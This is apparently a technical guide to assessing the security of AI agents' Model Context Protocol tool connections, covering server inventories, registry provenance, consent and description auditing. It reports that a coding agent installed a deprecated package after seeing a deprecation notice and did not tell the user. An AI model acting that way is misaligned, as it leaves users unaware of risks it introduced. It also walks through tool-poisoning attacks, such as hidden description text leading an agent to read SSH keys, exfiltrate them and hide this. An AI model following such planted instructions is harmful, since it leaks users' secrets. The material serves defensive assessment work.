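# Security Evaluation of Agent Tool Integrations: Server Inventory, Description Auditing, Consent and Credentials

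## How agents connect to tools and what an assessment examines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model only produces text, so every action depends on a tool, which is a function in another program that searches a database, edits a file or sends a message when the model requests it. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced many of those connections with one common set of messages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs, the libraries developers build on) had passed 400 million by July 2026.

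Connecting a tool to an agent adds third-party text to the model's input, and often gives third-party code or web services access to private data. A security assessment of tool integrations examines these connections in a deployed agent. The same model can be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another, depending on which tools employees have connected to it.

### Host, client and server

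The protocol divides the work among three components. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. A server is a local or remote program that offers tools. A client is the part of the host that connects to a server. Each client connects to exactly one server, so a host with five connected servers runs five clients.

The host is responsible for most of the security duties. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, it controls which connections exist, enforces consent, keeps the full conversation and governs what passes between servers. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. This isolation is a design principle, and a given product provides it only if the host's code enforces it.

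### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a support worker asks a desktop assistant for last week's complaints about late deliveries. The worker, an administrator or an installation script has already added an entry for a ticket server to the host's configuration. The entry usually holds a command to run if the server is local, or an address if it is remote.

The client then sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. A definition might look like this:

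```json
{
  "name": "search_tickets",
  "description": "Search customer tickets by keyword and date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string" },
      "since": { "type": "string", "description": "Earliest date" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The input schema defines the arguments the tool accepts. The annotations are the server operator's claims about the tool's behaviour, in this case that the tool changes nothing. Under the working draft of the Model Context Protocol page on tools, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

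Next, the host places the tool definitions in the model's context, the text that the model processes together with the user's request. The host usually includes each tool's name, description and schema, along with any descriptions nested inside the schema. Whoever controls the server therefore controls part of the model's input before any tool runs, and the user may never see that text.

The model picks a tool and writes its arguments, for example `search_tickets` with "late delivery" and a date. The host can then show an approval prompt. Some hosts prompt for every call and others reuse an earlier answer; the protocol permits both. If the call goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request and the server executes it with whatever access it has to the ticket database.

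Finally, the server returns a result, which can contain text, images, links or structured data, and the host adds it to the model's context. The model may then answer the worker or call another tool. Because customers wrote the tickets, their words are now in the same context as the worker's request. A sentence in a ticket that reads like an order can influence the next call, even when the server's operator is honest.

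### Local and remote servers

A local server normally uses the stdio transport. The Model Context Protocol transport page specifies that the client starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over standard input and output. Unless the host or the operating system confines it, the server runs with the user's rights, so it can open the user's files and use the network directly. An assessor who reads only the tool definitions will miss this risk, because hostile code in the package can use that access without going through the model.

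A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP. Its operator has no direct access to the user's disk, only to the arguments the client sends and whatever is reachable through the user's linked accounts. However, the operator can change the server at any time. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that this includes the response to `tools/list`, which can change without any action by the victim. A local package generally runs new code only after an update, but a configuration that fetches the newest version at every start removes most of that protection.

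Remote servers usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for them at a service without giving it their password. The user signs in at an authorization server, which issues the client an access token, a string that the client attaches to each request. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it until it expires or the issuer revokes it. A token's scopes are its named permissions, such as permission to read tickets but not delete them. Its audience is the service it is meant for, and no other service should accept it. The Model Context Protocol working draft on authorization requires the client to name the intended server when it asks for a token, and requires the server to reject tokens meant for any other.

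That draft makes authorization optional, so a remote server that requires no token can still conform. Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a server rejects a request because the token lacks a permission, the client asks for a new token covering both the scopes it requested before and those it now needs. The permissions in force on the day of the assessment may therefore be wider than those the user first granted. This scheme does not cover local servers, which should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a process receives when it starts.

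### What changed on 28 July 2026

The current version of the protocol is dated 2026-07-28, and its release announcement presents the move to a stateless protocol as the main change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The previous version, 2025-11-25, required client and server to begin with a handshake, though *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that a session identifier was optional. The new version drops both the handshake and the session identifier, and every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities. An older test script that opens with the handshake may fail against a server that accepts only the new version, but that failure is not evidence of a security control.

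Over HTTP, each request also gives its method in the `Mcp-Method` header and, for a tool call, the tool's name in `Mcp-Name`. A gateway, an intermediary through which an organisation routes its traffic, can therefore log which tool an agent called without parsing the message body. The arguments stay in the body, but if a server developer marks a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, the client copies its value into a header that every intermediary can read. Developers should not mark passwords or personal data. An assessor can search the schemas for the marker in a minute.

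A server can now attach a lifetime, `ttlMs`, to its tool list, and a client may reuse the list until the lifetime runs out. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that in the official Python SDK the default lifetime is zero, but the client's cache is on by default and will keep a list for up to 24 hours if the server operator requests it. The list the model received this morning can therefore differ from the one the server returns now. An assessor needs a copy of both, and can get the current list with the SDK's `refresh` mode, which forces a new request.

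The absence of a change notification is not evidence that a server's tools have stayed the same. A client receives these notifications only if it has opened a stream for them, and servers that support them are advised, but not required, to send them. A dishonest operator would leave them out.

The revision also changed what can appear on the user's screen. A server that needs a confirmation or a missing value in the middle of a call now returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this in the announcement as a way to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. This seems a good guard against accidents, but it cannot replace the host's own approval prompt because the server's operator writes the question. The same limit largely applies to MCP Apps,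 which lets servers supply pieces of user interface. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post lists this extension among the additions. A review that covers only tool descriptions would miss both the input requests and the supplied interfaces.

OAuth clients must now check which authorization server sent a response before they redeem the authorization code, and they must not reuse one authorization server's client credentials with another.

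The four earlier versions, dated 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18 and 2025-11-25, can remain in use alongside the new one. According to the Model Context Protocol versioning page, clients and servers may support several versions at once. When GitHub (2026) announced early support for the new revision in its own server, it noted that all the leading ("Tier 1") SDKs had preserved backwards compatibility. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products on release day. Features that the revision deprecates also keep working for at least twelve months under the normal policy. These include the older HTTP+SSE transport and sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model. An assessor in late 2026 should expect to find both old and new versions, sometimes in the same host, and should record the version for each connection. The version appears in every request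 on a new-style connection and in the handshake on an older one.

### Why consent falls to the implementer

A protocol governs the messages between two programs, but the host application shows the approval prompt to the user outside that exchange. A server therefore cannot determine from a `tools/call` request whether the host showed a prompt or whether anyone read it. A field declaring that the user agreed would not help much, since a carelessly built host could fill it in automatically.

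The overview of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), version 2025-11-25, sets out principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an analysis from November, likewise describes a protocol that specifies communication without enforcing authentication, authorization or access control.

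A host that never asks its user for consent departs from the protocol's advice without clearly breaking a binding rule. The principles include the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the same document gives such words their binding technical sense only when they are capitalised. The capitalised instruction that follows is a SHOULD, which in internet standards allows exceptions for good reason. The newer draft page on tools also uses SHOULD for having a human who can deny calls, and it adds that the protocol does not prescribe any particular form of user interaction.

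Conformance to the protocol is therefore poor evidence of safety. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby SDK passed every conformance test on both versions the project scores. An assessor can't tell from that result what a product built on the SDK shows its user, how long an approval lasts, or where the product stores its tokens. The implementer decides these things, so an assessor has to check them in the deployed product.

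### Three ways the layer fails

Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the model in a tool's definition or output to make the agent act against its user. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated it in 2025. A rug pull is a harmful change to a server or tool after someone has approved it. A shadow server is a connected server that the organisation responsible for security has not approved or does not know about.

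These failures compound one another, and each becomes worse when an agent has several servers. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog argues that risk depends on the whole working session, because users routinely combine tools from different sources. One tool may read private files, another may bring in text from strangers, and a third may send data out, yet each might pass a review on its own. The post relays a reader's proposal to label tools for these three properties, so that the host could block the combination once untrusted text has entered the session. However, the labels would come from the servers, and a hostile operator would mislabel the tool. An organisation could assign the labels itself after a review, but their accuracy would then depend on that review.

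### From questions to checks

An assessment has to answer five questions about a deployed agent:

- Which servers are connected to it?
- What text does the model receive from each of them?
- What did the user or administrator approve, and for how long?
- What has changed since that approval?
- Which data, credentials and other systems can each server reach?

The order of the assessment matters a little, because an assessor cannot audit the descriptions of a server that is missing from the inventory, and cannot detect a change without an earlier copy to compare against.

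Questions this broad have no pass or fail answer, so the assessor breaks them into checks. Each check has an object (the thing examined), a method, a pass condition written in advance, and evidence that a second person could inspect later. Assessors can use the three methods in SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to assessing security controls. Examining means reading or observing the object, such as a configuration file, a saved tool list, or a policy. Interviewing means questioning the people who run or use the system. Testing means making the system do something under known conditions and comparing the outcome with the expected one.

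The assessment method has to suit the claim being checked. An administrator can explain in an interview why a server was needed, which may not be written down anywhere. The same administrator's belief that the assistant "always asks first" still needs checking. Vendor documentation is somewhat more reliable, but it may describe another version or a setting that somebody switched off. A test is usually worth the extra hour when the claim is about what software does.

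Suppose the ticket server used by the support worker's assistant also offers `update_ticket`, which changes records. The draft page on tools recommends that, to avoid leaking data, clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. Here is one way an assessment could check this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | The assistant's approval prompt for `update_ticket` |
| Method | Test, on a practice copy of the ticket system: ask the assistant to add a comment of 2,000 characters, read the prompt, then refuse |
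| Pass condition | The prompt shows the server, the tool and the complete comment, and the server's log contains no `tools/call` request for `update_ticket` from the trial |
| Evidence | Screenshots of the prompt, the server log, the host's version and approval settings, the protocol version, the date |

The check uses a long comment because a prompt that cuts off its text after a few lines could hide copied data further down. It also uses the server log because a screenshot proves only what the host displayed, while the log records what the client sent. If the prompt shows only the first lines, the check fails even though the refusal worked, and the assessor records both facts. A pass applies to this version of the assistant under these settings, not to a colleague's machine where someone has already set the host to stop prompting.

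## Listing every connected server: one company's conflicting counts

An assessment starts with a list of the connected servers, but a company's own administration consoles may show different counts. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes the case of a reader named Dean and his Microsoft tenant, his organisation's area within Microsoft's cloud services. The Copilot connectors page in the Microsoft 365 admin center listed 122 MCP connections. Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI listed only 5 MCP servers, and the Applications page of Defender, Microsoft's security product, showed the same 5. A dedicated discovery service in Entra Global Secure Access, Microsoft's network access product, was still under development.

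These numbers can all be correct. The Copilot page lists the connectors available to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft's own MCP connectors are on unless an administrator disables them or limits them to certain groups. Connectors from partners or from the company itself are added after approval. The total can be large even if almost nobody uses the connectors. The other two pages list servers that Defender has discovered and classified, so any server Defender cannot detect is missing from both. Both pages show 5, but they rely on the same detection, so neither independently confirms the other.

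If each of the 122 connections is a different server, the two lists together contain between 122 and 127 servers, depending on how much they overlap. The real total may be higher because, as Trent points out, developers' machines often have servers in local configuration files, and other remote servers show up only in network traffic. The inventory should include every server found in any of these sources.

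This is one reader's account of one tenant, and Trent's post doesn't identify the 122 connections or the 5 servers. The account is good evidence that the consoles count different things, because the way the products work explains the gap. It can't be used to estimate how many shadow servers a typical company has.

### Six places to look

No single source covers both local programs and remote services. An assessor can collect from six and keep a dated copy of each export.

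| Source | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client configuration files | Local and remote servers that users, projects or coding agents have added | Machines and folders outside the collection; connectors stored in a vendor's cloud |
| Running processes | Local servers in use, including any that somebody started by hand | Local servers that are idle at that moment; remote servers |
| Administrators' connector lists | Servers the organisation permits in one particular assistant | Servers that users add in other products |
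| OAuth grants at the identity provider | Applications with access to company accounts, including leftovers from abandoned connections | Servers that use API keys, no login, or an outside authorization server |
| Gateway logs | Remote servers that agents called during the logged period | Local servers, idle servers, and traffic that bypasses the gateway |
| Network scans | Servers listening on the organisation's own addresses | stdio servers, and outside servers that its agents call |

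Configuration files are usually the best place to start. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, calls its file `mcp.json`. The assessor should search project folders as well as home directories, because a project can have its own configuration. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, note that some entries set environment variables for authentication besides a command or URL. These variables may contain live passwords or tokens, so the collection script should record their names but not their values. Hosts also let users switch a server off without deleting its entry, so the script should record whether each entry is active.

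A company that uses Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 can collect much of this centrally from Windows and macOS machines. Trent opens the list of local agents in the Defender portal and turns on its two MCP columns. He then queries the `AgentsInfo` table for rows where `Platform == "LocalAgents"` to get the agent, device, account and configured servers. The results cover only enrolled machines and supported agents.

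The assessor lists each host's running child processes with their full command lines, because the process name is often just `node` or `python` and only the arguments identify the package. One snapshot will miss a server that starts later, so a log of process starts is better if the company keeps one.

Each assistant with central administration needs its own connector export. For Copilot, Trent separates Microsoft's connectors from partner and custom ones and records which are on, for which groups, and whether dynamic tool discovery is in use. The OAuth export comes from the identity provider, the service employees use to sign in, and should include each application's scopes, users and date of last use. An OAuth grant identifies the application that obtained the token, which may be the host or a remote server that connects to another service, so matching grants to servers takes some manual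 work.

Gateway logs record only the traffic routed through the gateway. Microsoft says it registers all remote MCP servers it uses internally behind a gateway and restricts outbound calls with network policies. Without such a restriction, a client can bypass the gateway and connect to a server directly. Global Secure Access offers MCP traffic logging in preview. It recognises the protocol itself, so it can reveal private endpoints that no catalogue lists. For most traffic, however, it needs client software on the machine, forwarding of internet traffic, and TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic for examination. An empty log from a laptop without these is little evidence that the laptop has no MCP connections.

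DNS logs, which record the hostnames a machine looks up, are a cheaper fallback. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes application security guidance, includes shadow servers in a risk list. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, the OWASP entry calls for an inventory of endpoints together with DNS or proxy logs, and recommends a central installation gateway as the remedy.

Network scans find servers that accept connections. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 publicly reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began scanning for them. By 6 May its dataset held more than 21,000. Censys expected its numbers to change quickly as its scanners found more services and adoption grew, so the increase of about two thirds in eight days is a poor measure of growth in adoption. Changes in the count across the first few scans inside a company will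 probably be a poor measure for the same reason.

The assessor should also scan from inside the office network. Infosecurity Magazine cites a June 2025 report by Backslash Security, which examined 7,000 servers and found hundreds exposed to anyone on the same local network. The scanner should try both the older handshake and the newer stateless request.

### What to record for each server

Users choose the server names in configuration files, so those names are a poor way to identify servers. Three laptops may each have an entry called `github` that starts a different program. Trent identifies a remote server by its URL and a local one by its command and its package or path. The version belongs in a separate field, because otherwise each update will look like a new server.

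Here is an invented record for the ticket server used by the support worker's assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | `https://tickets.example/mcp` |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Origin | Hosted by the ticket system's vendor, whose documentation gives this URL |
| Version | Protocol 2025-11-25; the vendor publishes no software version |
| Transport | HTTP |
| Tools | `search_tickets`, `update_ticket`; definitions saved on 1 October 2026 |
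| Credentials | One OAuth token per user, with permission to read and write tickets; the assistant stores the tokens |
| Approval | 12 May 2026, by the security team, for support staff only |
| Used by | Desktop assistant, 14 employees |
| Found in | Connector list, laptop configurations, gateway log |

Most of these fields follow Trent's list, which also marks each server as sanctioned or shadow. His list has no version or approval date. An assessor needs both, because an approval from May might not cover tools the vendor added in August. If a local server fetches its newest package at every start, the version field should record that, along with the version that ran on the day of collection.

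The credentials field describes the type of secret, its permissions and where it is stored. It must never contain the secret itself, because anyone who stole the inventory would then have the secret too. The owner should be someone who can explain why the company needs the server and who will agree to remove it if nobody can justify keeping it.

### Reconciling three lists

Suppose a company has 60 laptops. Its connector list contains 4 servers, configuration files from 52 of the laptops contain 5, and the gateway log for the past 30 days contains 4. The assessor matches these 13 entries by URL or package and finds 8 distinct servers.

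| Server | Connector list | Laptop files | Gateway log | First finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved and in use |
| Customer database | Yes | No | Yes | Approved; a cloud assistant calls it through the gateway |
| Calendar | Yes | No | No | Approved; no sign of use |
| Wiki | Yes | Yes | No | Approved; no traffic despite active laptop entries |
| Local file server | No | Yes | No | IT manager produces an approval from March |
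| `server-github` | No | Yes | No | No approval; a developer's coding agent installed it |
| Meeting notes | No | Yes | Yes | No approval; one salesperson added it |
| PDF converter | No | No | Yes | No approval and no known configuration |

Only the ticket server appears in all three lists, so an inventory limited to servers confirmed by every source would have one entry. The two local servers could not have appeared in the gateway log because stdio traffic stays on the laptop. Interviews resolve the status of the local file server and identify the people responsible for `server-github` and the meeting notes server. Those two remain shadow servers until someone approves or removes them.

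The wiki and the PDF converter are still unexplained. For the wiki, the assessor asks an employee to run a search from a laptop, then looks for the call in the gateway log. If the search worked but the call isn't logged, laptop traffic is bypassing the gateway and the log is probably missing other servers too. For the PDF converter, the log should show the address of the calling machine. It could be one of the 8 laptops that sent no files, a build server that runs an agent, or a laptop whose user has since deleted the entry. The company can block the converter at the gateway in the meantime, and the inventory should list it as an open item with a named owner and a deadline.

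### Servers that coding agents install

The `server-github` row reflects a documented problem. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on a study of real coding session transcripts by Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow. A developer would ask for something like a GitHub server without naming a package, and the agent would install or suggest one that its maintainers had abandoned. In the GitHub example, the agent chose an archived reference server from Anthropic over GitHub's own maintained server. This happened in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and other products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

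In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often coding agents pick one.

Glow Labs also counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. One of them, `server-github`, was downloaded 185,239 times in one week. The packages are still in circulation, but download counts don't measure how many machines are affected, because automated builds and repeated starts can download the same package many times.

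The packages have four high-severity vulnerabilities. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets instructions into the agent's input can make the server start any program on the machine, even though the developer approved only web browsing. After Glow reported this, the maintainers said they had archived the server in May 2025, so the repository will get no fix. Glow had seen no exploitation.

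Ordinary security tools miss these servers. The agent starts them with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs a package from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, without adding it to a project's dependency file. Tools that scan dependency files therefore don't find the packages, and the flaws have no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that such tools match against. Software inventories list installed applications, and `npx` doesn't install the server as an application. Endpoint monitoring detects the process, but a trusted Node program running a public package looks routine.

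An assessor can find archived servers by searching configuration files and process arguments for `@modelcontextprotocol/` and comparing each package with the official repository. The repository lists seven current reference servers (Everything, Fetch, Filesystem, Git, Memory, Sequential Thinking and Time) separately from the archived ones. According to the archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* page reproduces, nobody maintains the archived code and it has no security guarantees.

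Telling the agent to check first is not enough. In one session the agent looked up a package on npm, got a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. Help Net Security suggests approving one server per service, preferably the service owner's, and checking npm's deprecation status as part of the approval. Glow has a commercial interest in the problem, and its researcher names security companies' own tools as a fix that works today. But anyone can check whether a package is archived, so this part of the finding doesn't depend on trusting Glow.

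### Checking where a server came from

A server can change owners and remain in active use. Li and Gao, of the University of Delaware, studied this using data they collected on 67,057 servers from six public registries in June and July 2025. Four registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly link to code hosted elsewhere, and over 99% of their 52,539 entries pointed to GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, host the files themselves.

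The researchers requested every linked page and found 1,379 dead links. They then checked whether the GitHub account in each dead link still existed, and in 212 cases it did not. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, so an attacker could register the name, recreate the repository and take over a listing that people already trust. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub was redirecting them from an account's old name to its new one. If somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository, the redirect stops and the link leads to that person's code.

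Li and Gao did not try to take over any of these accounts, so 212 and 304 are counts of apparent opportunities. Some of the deleted names may still have been in the 90-day waiting period.

An attacker can also take control of a genuine repository with a stolen token. Among 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so, the researchers found 9 GitHub tokens that server owners had published by mistake, and 5 still worked in July 2025. Such a token may let an attacker edit the owner's code. The researchers searched again later and found only one token, which had expired.

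The researchers also found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix, such as `package-mcp` and `package-mcp-server`. Different developers maintained the packages in 80.6% of the groups. Most of these cases may well be innocent, but a user can't tell from the name which package the service's owner wrote.

Li and Gao built these origin tests into MCPInspect, which screens a server before anyone connects it. MCPInspect checks the link, the account and the repository's contents, then downloads the code and looks for tool arguments that reach dangerous functions without validation. It flagged 833 servers as vulnerable and 18 for suspicious descriptions. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 vulnerable servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37, a precision of about 90%. They did not measure how many vulnerable servers MCPInspect missed. MCPInspect also cannot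 extract tools that a program registers in a loop. Some links led to the same repository, so the totals may count a server more than once.

For remote servers, the equivalent weakness is the domain name. The security vendor OX Security analysed 15,465 registry entries with 5,095 distinct hostnames. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by OX's research lead, reports that 2.3% of the hostnames, about 117, no longer resolve to any address. Six of these are on expired domains that anyone can buy for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to call the old server and could reply with their own tool definitions.

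Another 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, use consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. OX also reports that 15.6% of hostnames resolve to addresses outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. These locations matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, though a European company might be more concerned about the other 84%. An operator can also forward the data to another country after it arrives.

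News reports disagree on how many registries OX sampled. The Hacker News says five, while Infosecurity Magazine says three: the official MCP registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry. The choice of registries could change the results considerably, since Li and Gao found that the share of dead links ranged from 0.14% on Pulse MCP to 6.75% on mcp.so. OX's percentages also weight unused and popular servers equally, so a company should not apply them to its own inventory.

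OX Security's claim that it found "no guardrails and no review" in MCP marketplaces is too broad. OX itself reported that, in an earlier test, nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a malicious server but GitHub's managed registry blocked it. A company can reasonably prefer a registry that screens submissions, though a listing there is still weak evidence of who operates a server today.

For each server in the inventory, an assessor can test its origin in a few minutes:

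1. Find the package name or URL in the service owner's own documentation and compare it with the configuration entry.
2. Open the repository link and note any redirect, archive notice or missing account.
3. For a package, search for the same name with other prefixes and suffixes and compare the maintainers.
4. For a remote server, resolve the hostname, look up when the domain registration expires, and check whether the hostname belongs to a tunnelling service.

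The server passes if its current operator is the one named in the approval. The assessor keeps a dated record of the lookups. This test cannot show what a remote server does. The Hacker News points out that the operator may run code that differs entirely from the public repository.

### Signs of an incomplete inventory

The most useful figure to report with an inventory is its coverage. In the invented company, 52 of 60 laptops sent their configuration files, so the list of local servers covers only those 52. If a report gives the number of servers but not the number of machines examined, readers cannot tell that eight laptops are missing. Coverage also needs to be stated when a gateway log includes only the head office, or when a connector export comes from only one of the three assistants that employees use.

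Some gaps in the inventory show up as mismatches between sources. A remote server in the traffic log with no configuration entry means that the collection missed a machine or a folder. An OAuth grant that matches no server may be a leftover, or it may belong to a connection that nobody has listed. In an interview, an employee might mention a tool that isn't in the inventory. If a second collection a week later finds many new servers, either employees are adding them quickly or the first collection missed many. The dates on the configuration files may help to tell which.

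The assessor can also test the collection by planting harmless servers, with the company's permission. Someone adds a local server to one laptop's home directory, another to a project folder on a second laptop, and a remote server to a third laptop, then makes a call to each. The people who maintain the inventory run their normal collection without knowing where the test servers are. The check passes if all three appear in the inventory and the remote one also appears in the gateway log. If the server in the project folder is missing, the script probably searches only home directories, and the company needs to run the collection again on every laptop.

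## Auditing tool descriptions: the Invariant Labs demonstration and later tests

In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), two researchers demonstrated tool poisoning with a tool that adds two numbers. They connected it to Cursor and asked the agent for a simple sum. The tool's description began with an ordinary sentence about addition. Below it were instructions for the model to open Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. The agent opened both files and, also as instructed, copied them into an extra argument of the tool and hid this from the user by talking about arithmetic.

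Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary of the tool, and even the expanded view left out the part of the argument that contained the key. To the user, the call appeared to be an addition.

The attack worked because nothing in the model's context reliably distinguishes a note on how to use a tool from an attacker's instructions. Legitimate descriptions often contain instructions too, such as which date format to use or which tool to call first. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". The attack also relied on the agent's existing access to the files, whose contents it sent to the server through the extra argument. The published code just returned the sum, so a reviewer who read only the code would have found at most an unused parameter.

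In a second experiment, the researchers added a trusted server that sent email. They put a false claim in the addition tool's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to one address. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the message to the attacker's address and didn't mention the change. The attack worked without the agent calling the addition tool, because the tool's description was already in the context. An audit of the email server alone would have found nothing wrong, so an assessor has to read the definitions of every connected server, including unused ones.

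Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on only one product, reported no success rate, and recommended its own security software as part of the remedy. But the method was public and easy to repeat, and later researchers have repeated it. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), a post on the personal site of Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, argues that tool descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as untrusted code.

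### Capturing the definitions

The audit starts from the raw response to `tools/list`, since a settings page may shorten the text or omit fields. For a remote server, the assessor should send the request with the same kind of account, protocol version and client identity as the deployed host, because the operator could return different definitions to different callers. Long lists arrive in pages, and the assessor has to retrieve all of them.

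Capturing tool descriptions from a local server means starting it, which runs its code, so the assessor should do this on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials. Inspection software can also have flaws. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2025-49596, a critical vulnerability in Anthropic's official MCP Inspector that let attackers run code remotely.

The assessor also needs the tool list that the host sent to the model, because the host may use a cached list, rename tools or omit fields. A debug log or a company gateway for model traffic can supply this list. If neither exists, the assessor records that only the server's list was available.

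Reading the JSON in an ordinary editor is risky because some characters don't show up on screen. This short Python script prints every value in a saved tool list with its location, and replaces everything outside basic ASCII with a visible code:

```python
import json, sys

def walk(node, path="tools"):
    if isinstance(node, dict):
        for key, value in node.items():
            walk(value, f"{path}.{key}")
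    elif isinstance(node, list):
        for number, value in enumerate(node):
            walk(value, f"{path}[{number}]")
    else:
        print(ascii(path), ascii(node))

walk(json.load(open(sys.argv[1], encoding="utf-8")))
```

The output includes descriptions nested deep in the schema, default values, lists of permitted values and annotations. If the server supplies general instructions for the model, the assessor saves and reads those too.

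### Reading them

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Emoji and some scripts need them | Decode them and read the result |
| Instructions unrelated to the tool's function | Setup advice in the wrong place | Ask the maintainer to remove them |
| A reference to another server's tool | A documented integration | Find it in both vendors' documentation |
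| A parameter the function doesn't need | A leftover from an earlier version | Trace it through the code |
| A request to keep something from the user | Hardly any | Block the server until somebody explains it |
| A claim that the tool must run first or is better than others | A real order of steps, or advertising | Compare it with the other tools for the same job |
| A passage in another language | A translation | Translate all of it |

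The assessor has to judge whether references to other tools are appropriate. A ticket vendor might note in the description of `search_tickets` that `update_ticket` changes a ticket, which helps the model choose between two tools on the same server. But if the vendor mentions the company's email tool there, it is giving instructions about a system it doesn't run. The assessor can look up each tool name in the inventory to see which server it belongs to.

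Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested poisoned definitions on 18 models in July 2026 for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* and found that some of these signs matter more than others. Attacks written in Chinese or German and presented as a compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of trials. Attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3%, so a review limited to the main description would miss a field that attackers can use. Attacks using invisible characters failed in all 209 trials. Invisible characters are still worth searching for, because the search takes seconds and a tool for an English-speaking office seldom has a legitimate use for them.

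Comparing the description with the code is slower. For each tool, the assessor lists the behavior described, then finds the function that implements it and lists the files it opens, the addresses it contacts and what it does with each argument. MCPInspect, Li and Gao's screening tool, automates part of this for servers with public code. For a remote server, the assessor usually cannot see the running code and has to rely on tests.

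The description check passes if a named reviewer has read every field and can explain each instruction in terms of the tool's function. The evidence is the saved tool list, the script's output, the reviewer's notes and the date. A pass applies only to the saved text. A stored hash of that text, called a definition digest, would reveal a later change.

### Pattern scanners and model judges

A pattern scanner uses fixed rules to search tool definitions for suspicious text. The rules might match an imperative verb followed by a tool name or a web address, a long string of encoded characters, or the path of a password file. Scanning is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it misses attacks that the rule writers didn't anticipate. For example, a polite sentence about company policy can have the same effect on a model as a command in capitals.

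Shaikh and Montaruli built and tested such a scanner, which checked for instruction patterns, encoded content and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from ten public servers. The instruction patterns caught all 20. The encoding rule caught nothing because it checked for Base64 and hexadecimal text, while the encoded attacks used a simple letter substitution. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that named another tool on the same server for good reason. Most of the missed attacks used policy language, another language or invisible characters, or put the instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's output.

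Cisco's mcp-scanner, which companies can install today, did worse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of version 4.8.1 on 1,907 recorded sessions, some with tampered servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its alerts did not help identify tampered sessions. This was partly because some attackers had changed only the server's code, which no description scanner can detect. The researchers also ran the scanner offline with only its pattern rules, without Cisco's optional model-based analyser, which might have caught some of the reworded attacks.

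A model-based judge is a second language model that checks whether a tool definition looks hostile. It can detect malicious instructions that have been paraphrased or written in a foreign language, and it can flag file access as out of place in a tool that adds numbers. But the attacker's text may contain instructions aimed at the judge. The judge's answers can also vary from run to run, and an outside judging service receives the company's private tool definitions.

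Some systems combine the methods. Wang and colleagues describe one, MCP-Guard, that runs pattern rules, then a classifier trained on MCP attacks, and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The similarly named paper *MCPGuard* is mainly a survey of attacks and defences and gives no measured accuracy for any scanner, so it isn't evidence that a scanner works.

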